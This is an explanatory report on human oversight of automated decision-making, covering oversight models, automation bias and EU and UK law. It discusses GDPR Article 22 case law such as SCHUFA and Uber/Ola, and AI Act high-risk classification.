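# Human oversight of AI: what the law asks of people and how much control they have

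## What human oversight means and what it needs

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means monitoring an AI system, judging its outputs and intervening when something goes wrong. An organisation assigns this task to a person, whom lawmakers and researchers variously call a reviewer, operator, supervisor or user. "Overseer" here covers all of these. Lawmakers increasingly ask for an overseer where software helps decide who gets a job, a loan, a benefit or a medical treatment. For example, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee the systems the Act classes as high-risk.

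A caseworker in a welfare office might approve several hundred algorithmic recommendations a day. Approving 300 in an eight-hour day leaves 96 seconds for each, even without breaks. No recommendation takes effect until the caseworker approves it, and they may refuse any of them, but it is unclear whether they are in control.

Polish job centres worked in a similar way between 2014 and 2019. A scoring system sorted unemployed people into three groups using 24 data points, including age, gender, disability and time out of work, and the group determined what help a person could apply for. The clerk could accept or refuse the result. Early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* show that clerks overrode the computer in just under 1 in 100 cases, mainly because they lacked the time to consider a case in detail, but also because they feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned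 the decision. A low override rate proves little by itself, since staff have nothing to correct when a system is nearly always right. But clerks are unlikely to have simply agreed with this one, because 44% of local job centres told a government evaluation that the profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. *How context matters* (2025), a mixed-methods study of the same algorithm, found that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology all shaped what staff could do as overseers, whereas earlier research had concentrated on the limits of human cognition.

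### In the loop, on the loop and above it

With a human in the loop, no decision takes effect until a person has acted on it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by default while a person monitors it and can step in. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace the image of the loop with a causal test, which is whether the process would produce a decision without the person. The person is a "gate" if it would not, and a "switch" if it would but the person can stop or change the result. The two can look almost alike, and they sit next to each other on a well-known scale of automation. At level 5, the computer acts once the human approves, so an overseer who does nothing blocks the action. At level 6, the human has a limited time to veto, so an overseer who does nothing lets the action through.

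A single machine can combine several oversight arrangements. Baum and Laux imagine a car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change, chooses its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than any driver could intervene. People can influence the braking only beforehand, for instance by adjusting the distance at which it triggers.

That last kind of influence leads to a more general form of control, in which people decide whether to use a system at all, for which cases and within what limits. Policy documents sometimes call this "human in command". Baum and Laux have no exact equivalent, but two of their categories come close. In "anticipatory" involvement, people set boundaries in advance and revise them after seeing how the system behaves. In "asynchronous" involvement, they review past decisions at intervals and adjust the system for the future. Neither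 helps an applicant whose case has just been decided wrongly, but this form of control reaches far more cases. Polish clerks changed about one result in a hundred, while the Polish government abolished the whole scheme after a defeat in the Constitutional Court and criticism from auditors and campaigners.

A gate, which lets nothing past without a human act, does not always protect people better than a switch, because the human may approve outputs without examining them. Someone who does this is rubber-stamping, but still counts as a human in the loop. Suppose that 15 of the caseworker's 300 daily recommendations are wrong. At 96 seconds a case, the caseworker will probably miss any error that shows only on a careful reading of the file. Suppose instead that routine cases go through by default, and the caseworker reviews only the 30 in which the records conflict or the system reports low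 confidence, at 16 minutes each. If 10 of the 15 errors are among those 30, the caseworker has a fair chance of finding all 10. The other five reach applicants without any human having looked, so the protection depends on which cases are selected for review.

Baum and Laux conclude that a well-run switch can protect people more than a perfunctory gate. They reserve the word "oversight" for the corrective role, though legal writing often uses it for both roles. They also concede that someone who monitors a process without taking part in it must stay vigilant with little of the engagement that makes vigilance easy.

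### What makes oversight effective

Because a person's presence guarantees so little, laws and guidelines ask for oversight that is "meaningful" or "effective". The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, defines both words in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). It calls oversight meaningful when a person takes an active part that improves the quality of the system's decisions, and has the power and position to monitor the system in substance rather than as a formality. It calls oversight effective when the person's involvement has a tangible good effect on outcomes, above all by preventing or reducing harm, but also by making decisions fairer, more reliable and easier to account for. The first definition is mainly about the person's role and the second about results, though both include better decisions.

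*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of demand on an effective overseer. The least demanding is handover, where the person takes charge once the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. Error detection is harder because the overseer must recognise a bad output that the system presents as a good one. The most demanding is synergy, where person and system together do better than either would alone, which requires the overseer to correct the wrong outputs and leave the right ones in place.

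*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) starts from the aim of reducing risk and derives four conditions that the person overseeing an AI system must meet.

- **Causal power.** The overseer can change the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work gives only a "pseudo-option". The EDPS offers a real case: in 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and its external advisory group had no power to alter how the regulator applied it.
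- **Epistemic access.** The overseer knows enough about the situation to see that a risk exists and what would avert it. In the Basque Country, judges and police officers received scores for the likelihood of severe violence by an intimate partner, but according to the EDPS they often lacked the training to interpret them.
- **Self-control.** The overseer can decide on a course of action and carry it out. Severe lack of sleep removes this ability, and so can the job itself: Sterz and colleagues describe someone watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles, work so uneventful that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering.
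- **Fitting intentions.** The overseer wants to reduce the risk. A racist who supervises a university admissions system could use the power to override against the very applicants whom oversight should protect.

Overseers can have unfitting intentions without being malicious. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax data and issued debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices, but many processed them without proper review because management set targets for volume. The EDPS classes this as a failure of intention, but it was at least as much a failure of the organisation, which gave its overseers a goal that conflicted with their task.

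Sterz and colleagues point out that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make someone morally responsible. An overseer who lacks any of them is therefore both ineffective and not to blame for the harm that follows. An employer may still blame the overseer, a pattern the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish named the "moral crumple zone".

All four conditions can be met to different degrees, and a measure that strengthens one may weaken another. For example, people who must justify their conduct may pay closer attention. But if they have to file a report each time they override the system, and doubt they could defend doing so, they may accept an output they believe is wrong. The Polish clerks' fear of repercussions fits this description well.

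### Automation bias and the ironies of automation

An overseer may meet every condition on the first day and then, through doing the work, stop meeting some of them. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output, or to miss what it omits, without checking enough independently. Researchers distinguish two kinds of error that result. In an error of commission, the person acts on a wrong output, as when a clerk confirms that a job seeker belongs in the wrong group. In an error of omission, the person fails to act because the system gave no warning, as when the clerk overlooks an impending eviction because none of the 24 data points records it. Errors of omission are harder to find afterwards because the file contains no wrong output.

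Carelessness is only part of the cause. When a system works reliably, people can reasonably turn their attention to other things, and a long run without bad consequences then produces what psychologists call "learned carelessness". The system's output also affects how a person reads the evidence. Sterz and colleagues explain that a judge who has seen a high score for the risk of reoffending selectively notices the facts that agree with it.

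The EDPS gives Durham as an example of automation bias. From 2017, police there used a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers still made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool. Some writers call this arrangement "quasi-automation". The example is weak evidence of bias, because officers who agreed with the tool on the merits would have followed it just as often. Showing bias requires knowing what people do when the output is wrong.

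A large volume of AI output is hard to check independently, even for people who want to do it. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of two exercises with 41 student answers each, which comes to less than 15 seconds an answer. Participants often tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. These were small design workshops that recorded how people experienced the task, so we can't tell from them how many grading errors went unnoticed.

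The loss of skill is an older worry. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about process plants, with examples from the flight deck. She argued that designers regard the operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can, leaving the operator with the tasks that nobody knew how to automate. The operator also has to take over when conditions are abnormal, which is when the work is hardest, but manual skill fades without use. Knowledge of how the plant behaves develops only through practice and feedback, and is harder to recall the less often it is needed. An operator who has not been running the process also lacks a current picture of its state. Manual operators used to come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to build one up. Bainbridge suspected that the first automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next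 generation would not have.

Bainbridge found similar problems with monitoring. Vigilance studies had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Alarms help, but someone must notice when they fail. Asking operators to keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Monitoring also raises a question of principle. If an organisation brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough, by what standard does the human reject the computer's decision? She called the monitor's task "impossible" and concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

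Her paper argues briefly from earlier studies of industrial control, and not all of it applies to office work. A caseworker handles one file after another rather than watching a dial that never moves. The point about skill decay does apply, because someone who has confirmed profiles for five years has assessed few people from scratch in that time, and a new recruit may never have done so. The puzzle has an answer when the overseer knows something the system does not, for example from talking to the applicant, but not when the overseer sees only the same data as the model.

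### Meaningful human control

A related phrase, "meaningful human control", comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets after launch without further human intervention. The campaign organisation Article 36 put forward the principle that humans, not computers, should remain in control of decisions to use lethal force and morally responsible for them. Many states and scholars endorsed it, though no one had worked out what it required of a designer. Some writers thought that careful planning under NATO's existing targeting procedures would preserve control. Others insisted that a human operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. This disagreement resembles the one between general control and a human in the loop.

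In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) supplied a theory of such control. They agreed that presence in the loop is not enough, since a person may only press a button by reflex when a light goes on. Their account draws on a school in the philosophy of free will that holds that people are responsible for their actions when they have rational control over them. It sets two necessary conditions. Under "tracking", the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings. Under "tracing", every outcome must be traceable to at least one human in the chain of design and operation.

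Neither condition requires a person to approve each decision, and both can fail even when someone does. The Polish government said that profiling would tailor support to individual needs. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found that single mothers, people with disabilities and rural residents were more likely than others to be put in the group that job centres helped least. A system that steers help away from people in need does not track the reason it was introduced. Tracing a decision back to the people responsible would also lead beyond the hurried clerk to the officials who set the scoring rules.

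### Why lawmakers ask for a human

The most common reason for oversight is to catch errors. Lawmakers hope that people will recognise discriminatory outputs and judge unusual cases better than a model, and people can also take over when a system breaks down. Another reason is to respect dignity, which some argue requires human judgement in decisions that shape someone's life, however accurate the machine. The purest version of this argument, from the weapons debate, is that it is wrong in principle to let a machine control whether a person lives or dies. Lawmakers also want to avoid a "responsibility gap", where no one can fairly be held responsible for harm.

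These aims can require different people in different positions. To catch errors, an organisation may do best with an analyst who never sees an individual file, because unfair treatment of a group often shows only across many decisions. Gaube and colleagues therefore add two layers to the real-time checking of single outputs. "Systemic" oversight covers the system's behaviour over time, and "compliance" oversight covers whether it meets legal and contractual duties. If the evidence showed that human review made results worse, the aim of catching errors would be a reason to remove the reviewer.

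However, the analyst does nothing to protect applicants' dignity. An applicant who wants a human to consider her case needs someone to read it, and preferably to hear her, even if the outcome stays the same. Responsibility requires yet another person, one with enough authority and knowledge to answer for the system. That person will often be a manager or a developer, and seldom the most junior employee in the process.

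Combining the roles in one person saves money but creates conflicts. Sterz and colleagues describe a human resources manager who must invite only the best candidates to interview and also guard against unfairness in the AI system that ranks them. If the manager can correct unfairness only by inviting more candidates with lower rankings, the two duties conflict.

### Perceived and actual control

Perceived control is how much influence over an outcome the overseer, the affected person or the public believes the human has. Actual control is how much the human's involvement changes outcomes, especially when the system is wrong. The EDPS warns that organisations and affected people may assume that a human will catch any anomaly, and so rely on the system more than they should. Gaube and colleagues describe an "illusion of human control" where overseers are responsible for preventing harm but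 lack the means to do so. The policy scholar Ben Green goes further and argues that the promise of oversight can legitimise flawed systems.

People outside the organisation are especially badly placed to judge how much control a human reviewer has. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025), a study of how fair algorithmic decisions seem to the people subject to them, treats human intervention as requiring both the competence and the authority to change an output. Someone who receives a letter promising human review usually cannot verify that the reviewer has either. Employees can also underestimate their own control. Those with full authority to override an output may believe that they dare not use it, and so exercise less control.

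Override rates are a poor measure of actual control. If 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, an overseer who overrides 10 of the wrong ones leaves 40 errors. Another who overrides 10 wrong ones and 90 right ones misses 40 errors and adds 90, leaving 130, compared with 50 if nobody had checked. A rate of zero doesn't prove that control is absent either, because, as Baum and Laux observe, a watchful person who lets a sound decision pass would have stopped a defective one. Testing whether the caseworker with 300 recommendations a day is in control would require deliberately including some wrong ones and counting how many the caseworker corrects.

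## European data protection law: when a person's involvement counts

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data since May 2018, restricts solely automated decisions, in which no person takes a real part, and gives extra rights to the people they affect. The restriction does not apply if an organisation can show real human involvement, so courts and regulators have had to work out what a person must do for their involvement to count.

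### How Article 22 works

Article 22 applies only to a decision about an individual that is based solely on automated processing and that has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. Automated processing includes profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things such as someone's health, reliability or performance at work. Recital 71, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. Recitals guide interpretation but, unlike the articles, are not legally binding.

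The organisation that decides why and how to use the data (the "controller" in the GDPR) may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. A controller that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards. Tighter limits apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin. The controller must also give people meaningful information about the logic involved.

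Human involvement matters both before and after a decision is made. If a person takes part beforehand, the decision can fall outside Article 22. If nobody does, the affected person can often demand a human review afterwards. Applicants who give up after an automatic refusal don't get this review, because they have to ask for it.

The EU's restriction on solely automated decisions comes from Article 2 of the French data protection law of January 1978. Under that article, a court could not use an automated profile of someone's personality as a basis for judging their behaviour. An administration or a company could use one, as long as it was not the only basis for the decision. The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive adopted the weaker rule, as a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated evaluation. The GDPR kept that structure, added explicit consent to the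 exceptions and made human intervention a minimum safeguard.

When the European Commission explained its draft of the Directive in 1992, it worried that software's results look objective, so a human decision-maker may give them too much weight and abandon their own responsibility. This describes automation bias in someone who still makes the decision, but the rule lawmakers adopted covers only decisions that no person makes.

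That mismatch gives companies an incentive to avoid Article 22 by adding a token human step. Suppose two lenders reject the same applicant on the same credit score. At the first, software sends the refusal on its own. The lender needs one of the three grounds, and if it relies on a contract or consent, the applicant can demand a human review and contest the result. At the second, an employee looks at the screen for a few seconds and clicks "confirm". If that click counts as human involvement, the lender needs none of the three grounds and the applicant loses those extra rights, although nobody has examined her file in either case. The GDPR's general rules on lawful, fair and accurate processing still apply to both lenders.

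### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

A company can also escape the rules by dividing the work, so that one organisation calculates and another decides. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered this in December 2023 in a case involving SCHUFA, a private German credit agency that supplies banks and other businesses with scores. A score is the probability that a person will do something, such as repay a loan. SCHUFA calculates it by assigning the person to a group with similar characteristics and assuming that they will behave as the group has.

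The case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman identified only as OQ, after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said it only supplied information to its business partners, who made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in June 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22.

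In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU considered the three conditions in turn. On the first, it noted that the GDPR does not define "decision" and that recital 71 says a decision may include a "measure". It concluded that the concept is broad enough to cover the result of a creditworthiness calculation. On the second, everyone agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling and that software did it. On the third, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse consumers' loan applications in almost all cases when the score is insufficient. A score with that much influence affects the person significantly, so the Court treated the score itself as the decision.

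The Court supported this reading by pointing out that the alternative would leave a gap in legal protection and risk letting companies circumvent Article 22. If only the bank's refusal counted as an automated decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic of its score. The bank might have to, but it generally does not have the information, so OQ's right to an explanation would go unfulfilled.

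The Court also settled an older dispute about the words "right not to be subject" in Article 22. It held that the article lays down a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not anyone complains. Some had read the words as a right that a person must invoke, like a right to object.

A loan officer's involvement does not change this result. The Court tested for automation at the point where SCHUFA produced the score, and considered what a loan officer did with it afterwards only to establish how strongly lenders relied on it. By the same reasoning, the Polish profiling of unemployed people would be hard to describe as a human decision, since clerks rarely changed its results.

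The judgment depends heavily on facts that the CJEU did not examine. A commentary in Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the other conditions were more clearly met than the requirement that the score be a decision, and that the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's description on that point. The Court did not say how heavily a bank must rely on a score for it to count as a decision. A score that leads to refusal in 95% of cases probably qualifies, but one that leads to refusal in 60% might not. SCHUFA's legal position therefore depends partly on how its customers behave. If a bank started to weigh each applicant's salary, savings and payment history seriously, the same score might no longer be a decision when SCHUFA sent it to that bank.

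The CJEU did not hold that SCHUFA had acted unlawfully. A solely automated decision is allowed if an exception covers it, and German law has a provision on credit scoring that might qualify. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about that provision because it regulates the use of scores but not their production. According to a summary by the law firm Michalsons, the CJEU sent the case back to Wiesbaden to decide whether the German exemption applied.

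### Uber and Ola: a review that counted for little

The CJEU did not have to judge the quality of a human review, because nobody claimed that a SCHUFA employee had reviewed OQ's score. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had faced that question eight months earlier, in its judgments of 4 April 2023 on the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Drivers brought the cases with support from a British drivers' union and the campaign group Worker Info Exchange. Several had lost access to their Uber accounts and could no longer work on the platform after the company's systems flagged suspected fraud.

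Uber replied that people had made these decisions. It said that its software detected suspicious patterns, that employees in a specialised risk team then investigated them, and that a permanent deactivation needed the agreement of two employees. The Amsterdam District Court had accepted this account in 2021 and ruled that the deactivations were not solely automated.

The appeal court looked for proof that Uber's employees had meaningfully reviewed the decisions. Uber had not made clear what qualifications or level of knowledge the employees had. They worked at an office in Kraków, far from the drivers, and the drivers could not give their side before losing their accounts. The court found too little evidence of human intervention and concluded that the employees' part was little more than a symbolic act. It held that Article 22 applied, which entitled the drivers to an explanation of the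 automated decisions. Uber had argued that disclosure would reveal trade secrets and help fraudsters, but the court did not think this justified giving the drivers no explanation.

The ruling on human review rests mostly on what Uber failed to show. The court had no log of how long the employees spent on each case or how often they cleared a driver whom the software had flagged. Some of them may have investigated carefully, but only Uber could have produced such records, and the drivers could hardly have proved how its employees reviewed their cases. Placing the burden of proof on the company makes the rule usable. It also means that a second signature doesn't help the company's case unless the company can show what either signatory knew and did.

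The Ola judgment concerned the effects of automated profiling more than what a reviewer did. Ola gave drivers a "fraud probability score" and kept earnings profiles that could influence which work they received. The court ordered the company to explain how it used both. Together, the judgments extended Article 22 beyond single, drastic decisions such as dismissals to the routine allocation of work.

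### What regulators look for

The Amsterdam court's concerns match WP251, guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in February 2018. The Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) quotes them at length in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*. Under WP251, a controller cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles without actually influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated. The person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The GDPR requires a risk assessment for high-risk processing, and controllers should also use it to record how much human involvement there is and at what stage.

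WP251 gives an example of a decision outside the rule, in which a person reviews a software recommendation and considers other factors before deciding. The AEPD borrows the British regulator's example of a decision the rule covers, in which a system measures a factory worker's productivity and sets the pay for each shift directly from the result. Most disputes involve decisions somewhere between these two.

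The AEPD breaks the assessment into four parts. The first is legal competence, meaning that the person's job includes the power to change the outcome. In the AEPD's example, a prisoner applies for parole and the file contains an algorithmic prediction of reoffending. A prison officer handles the case but cannot change the prediction or the decision, so the judge's involvement matters rather than the officer's.

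The person also needs the training to judge the output. For an automated diagnosis, the AEPD expects a health professional in the relevant specialty, because someone with a general background would not know enough to dispute the result. Third, the person needs to be independent and diligent. An organisation that has spent heavily on a system may discourage staff from questioning it, limit how many outputs they may dispute or penalise them for doing so. Staff and their supervisors may also defer to the system as an authority. The AEPD therefore recommends continuous review of the process and, in some cases, more than one overseer.

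The last part, means, covers the procedure, information, tools and time available. A person must be able to intervene before the decision takes effect, which may be impossible if the system decides whether someone can board a flight that is about to leave. The person must also be able to see the individual's data, the system's limits and any relevant circumstances it ignored. As an example of too little time, the AEPD imagines an employee who must oversee decisions on 100 hundred-page reports a day. That is about 21 pages a minute over an eight-hour day, and the employee may have other duties.

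These criteria largely cover the conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues derived, and California's definition of human involvement uses similar elements. The criteria are more useful for ruling out bad arrangements than for confirming good ones. For example, 21 pages a minute is clearly too many for a person to review. But the AEPD sets no minimum time per case or minimum rate of disagreement, and a well-trained specialist with full authority and ample time may still accept a wrong output. The phrase in WP251 about actual influence on the result comes closest to a test of outcomes, but neither document explains how a controller should measure that influence.

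### HART and quasi-automation

The Durham police tool HART (Harm Assessment Risk Tool) shows how hard it can be to classify decisions that are neither fully automated nor fully human. Observers quoted by the EDPS say its risk scores guided officers' decisions to charge a suspect or release them onto a rehabilitation programme called Checkpoint. Ben Wagner calls such arrangements "quasi-automation", because the person relies so much on the system's recommendation that they add little to the decision. The GDPR does not cover police investigations, but separate European and British legislation applies a similar restriction to the police.

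Under the WP251 test, whether a decision counts as human depends on what the officer did. An officer who considered the suspect's circumstances, the victim's account and the score made a human decision, even if it agreed with the score, while one who routinely copied the score did not. Officers using the same tool in the same police station could therefore make both kinds of decision, and the paperwork might look identical.

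Applying the SCHUFA reasoning, a court could ask how strongly officers generally drew on the scores. But in SCHUFA, one company produced the score and another made the decision without being able to explain the score. A police force that runs its own tool can be asked to explain both, so a court would have less need to apply that reasoning.

Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS advises organisations to presume that the process is automated and provide oversight as if the system were acting alone. The EDPS offers this as practical advice, not as an interpretation of the law, and does not claim that every recommendation system makes automated decisions. The presumption would still change organisations' incentives, because they could no longer treat staff involvement as a reason to provide less oversight.

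### The United Kingdom: from prohibition to safeguards

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of that version with Articles 22A to 22D. The solicitor Emma Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that this turns a general prohibition with narrow exceptions into a more permissive framework built on safeguards. The change took effect on 5 February 2026 and does not apply to earlier decisions.

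A British lender that wants to refuse loans automatically can now rely on an ordinary legal basis for using personal data, such as its legitimate interests, instead of having to fit one of three exceptions. As safeguards, it must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Much stricter rules still apply to decisions that use sensitive data. The law firm Slaughter and May, in *New ICO guidance on ADM*, describes the position as more relaxed for decisions that don't use such data and more onerous for those that do. An employer whose screening software draws on health records could therefore be almost prohibited from automating its decisions, while one that uses only qualifications and work history has considerable freedom.

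The Act also puts the test of human involvement into legislation, whereas the EU relies on guidelines. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. This factor is useful in cases like HART, since a person who adds nothing to a profile has a weak claim to have made the decision. The Act does not list what makes involvement meaningful, but ministers can make regulations on whether particular kinds of involvement qualify.

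The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on automated decision-making and profiling on 31 March 2026, and the consultation closed on 29 May, according to the law firm Freeths in *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) still presents the new text as a draft, with the previous guidance available until the final version replaces it. The law is already in force, so organisations have to apply it while the guidance may still change.

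The ICO's draft guidance describes the reform as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. *Automated decision making*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin, sets out the test: a system makes a decision about a person, the decision is significant, and there is no meaningful human involvement. The ICO proposes to read "decision" broadly, as the CJEU did. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* explains that someone must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change the outcome. A right to appeal afterwards is a safeguard, but the decision still counts as automated.

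Alongside the draft guidance, the ICO reported on discussions with more than 30 employers about automated recruitment. According to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*, one of the main findings was that employers often rely solely on automated tools without effective human oversight. The ICO's draft impact assessment for the guidance (ICO, 2026) also refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The group of employers is too small to show how common the problem is across the country, but the finding suggests that some organisations make solely automated decisions without recognising them as such.

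The reform lets employers automate openly in most cases, which weakens the incentive to add a token human but does not remove it. The rights to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result apply only to solely automated decisions, so an organisation that wants to avoid handling challenges still has a reason to claim that a person was involved. Unlike a prohibition, which protects even an applicant who never complains, a right of challenge helps only those who know about the decision and have the time and confidence to dispute it.

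### The EU's proposed rewriting of Article 22

The EU is considering a smaller change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify EU digital law. It would replace Article 22's "right not to be subject" to solely automated decisions with a statement of when controllers may take them. The three grounds would stay the same, but the text would add that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it.

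That addition matters because a human could take almost any decision about a contract. A bank clerk, for example, can assess a loan application, though more slowly than a computer. If the mere possibility of a human decision means that automation is not "necessary", the contract exception covers very little, and an online lender must rely on consent or a specific law. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, calls the addition the Commission's most useful clarification of Article 22. He supports the wider reform, on which the International Center for Law & Economics had submitted comments to the Commission. He argues more broadly that lawmakers should settle such questions in binding text and not leave them to data protection authorities, whose interpretations he considers too strict. Another argument for the addition, which he does not make, is that a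 lender that can rely on the contract exception has less reason to employ someone to click "confirm".

Opponents see the change as a loss of protection. In a position paper, European Digital Rights (EDRi, 2026), a network of campaign groups, treats the proposal's move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions as one of its main concerns about the package. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, similarly argues that the Commission wants to abandon the general ban and make automated decisions easier.

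The wording alone only partly supports this objection. A rule that allows solely automated decisions "only where" one of three grounds applies still forbids all the others. But the CJEU relied on the existing text when it found a prohibition in principle, and new wording would give companies a reason to contest that finding. The objection is stronger against the change to the contract exception. If automation can count as necessary even when a human could make the decision, a company could come close to making it necessary by designing its service without staff. People who need a loan or a job may have little choice but to accept those terms. They would still have the right to human intervention afterwards, but it helps only those who ask for it.

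Member states have pulled back from parts of the proposal. The first compromise text in the Council of the EU, which represents their governments, appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22, and EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed this. According to Barczentewicz, the Council's text of 21 May 2026 kept the Commission's broader rewrite but restored the phrase "right not to be subject", and with it the prohibition that the CJEU had found in those words. It kept the clarification about contracts only in a recital, which could influence a court but not bind it. The text also gave the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, the job of specifying criteria for profiling decisions under Article 22. Barczentewicz objects to giving the Board this influence, though a reader who thinks the present tests are too vague might welcome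 more detailed criteria.

Agreement was delayed in late June, when the Council removed the item from its agenda after Germany and seven other member states asked for more time, as the Czech business association AAVIT reports in *Digital Omnibus*. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and its *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents that position as a simplification of data protection, privacy and cyber reporting rules. The May wording indicates what governments wanted on Article 22, but it may not match what they agreed five months later. Press accounts of the October position concentrate on other subjects and conflict on a central one, the definition of personal data. The Brussels Times, in *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, reports that the current definition would stay, while The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data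 use*, which draws on the privacy group noyb, reports that member states want to narrow it.

The European Parliament had not adopted a position by then. Its two lead committees published a joint draft report in June that largely preserved the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Members presented the report on 13 July and left negotiations on amendments until after the summer, according to Tar's *EU lawmakers' first draft sets stage for changes to Digital Omnibus package* (2026). The Paypers cites noyb as saying that most members of the centre-right European People's Party have tended to favour looser digital rules, the centre-left has defended the existing ones, and far-right groups have increasingly opposed the proposals.

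The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) records that national leaders called in March for agreement on all the pending simplification packages before the end of 2026. That leaves little time, since the Council and Parliament can begin talks only once Parliament has a position. Until both institutions adopt a final text, Article 22 applies as it has since 2018, with the prohibition that the CJEU read into it and the 2018 guidelines on what a human must do.

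## The EU AI Act: building systems that people can oversee

Whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies depends on what a person did in a particular decision. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, also regulates an earlier stage, the design of the system. The provider, which develops a high-risk AI system and supplies it under its own name, must build it so that people can oversee it. The deployer, which uses the system, must then assign suitable people to oversee it. An employer that buys software for ranking job applicants is a deployer, and one that develops such software for its own use is both. Neither duty applies yet, because in July 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

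### A human reviewer does not change the category

Some systems count as high-risk because they belong to a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device or a lift. Others count because they are meant for a use listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement, migration, and essential services such as credit and public benefits.

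Under the GDPR, real human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation on 19 May, rule out a similar exemption from the AI Act's high-risk category. A provider can't avoid that category by requiring a recruiter to approve every output, because the category depends on the system's intended purpose, which a human reviewer doesn't change. The Act requires oversight because a system is high-risk, so a provider can't use that oversight to show that it isn't.

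Human involvement can still matter indirectly, by helping to show that a system's own task is limited enough to be exempt. Article 6(3) exempts a system on the Annex III list if it only performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already completed, detects patterns in past human decisions or prepares for an assessment. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people.

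The European Commission's employment examples include a tool that scores applicants and names a "top 5". Recruiters can override its rankings, but the tool is still high-risk because the rankings are a primary input to their decisions. Another high-risk example is software that checks applicants' backgrounds and labels them low, medium or high risk. Human review is formally part of the process, but an employer may exclude "high risk" applicants before anyone opens their files. A tool that schedules interviews and one that only confirms professional accreditations against an official register are both exempt.

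The draft guidelines also treat components as one system if together they materially influence a decision about a person, even if some would be exempt on their own. The same applies to AI agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. A company therefore could not avoid the rules by splitting its ranking tool into a CV reader, a scorer and a module that draws up the shortlist.

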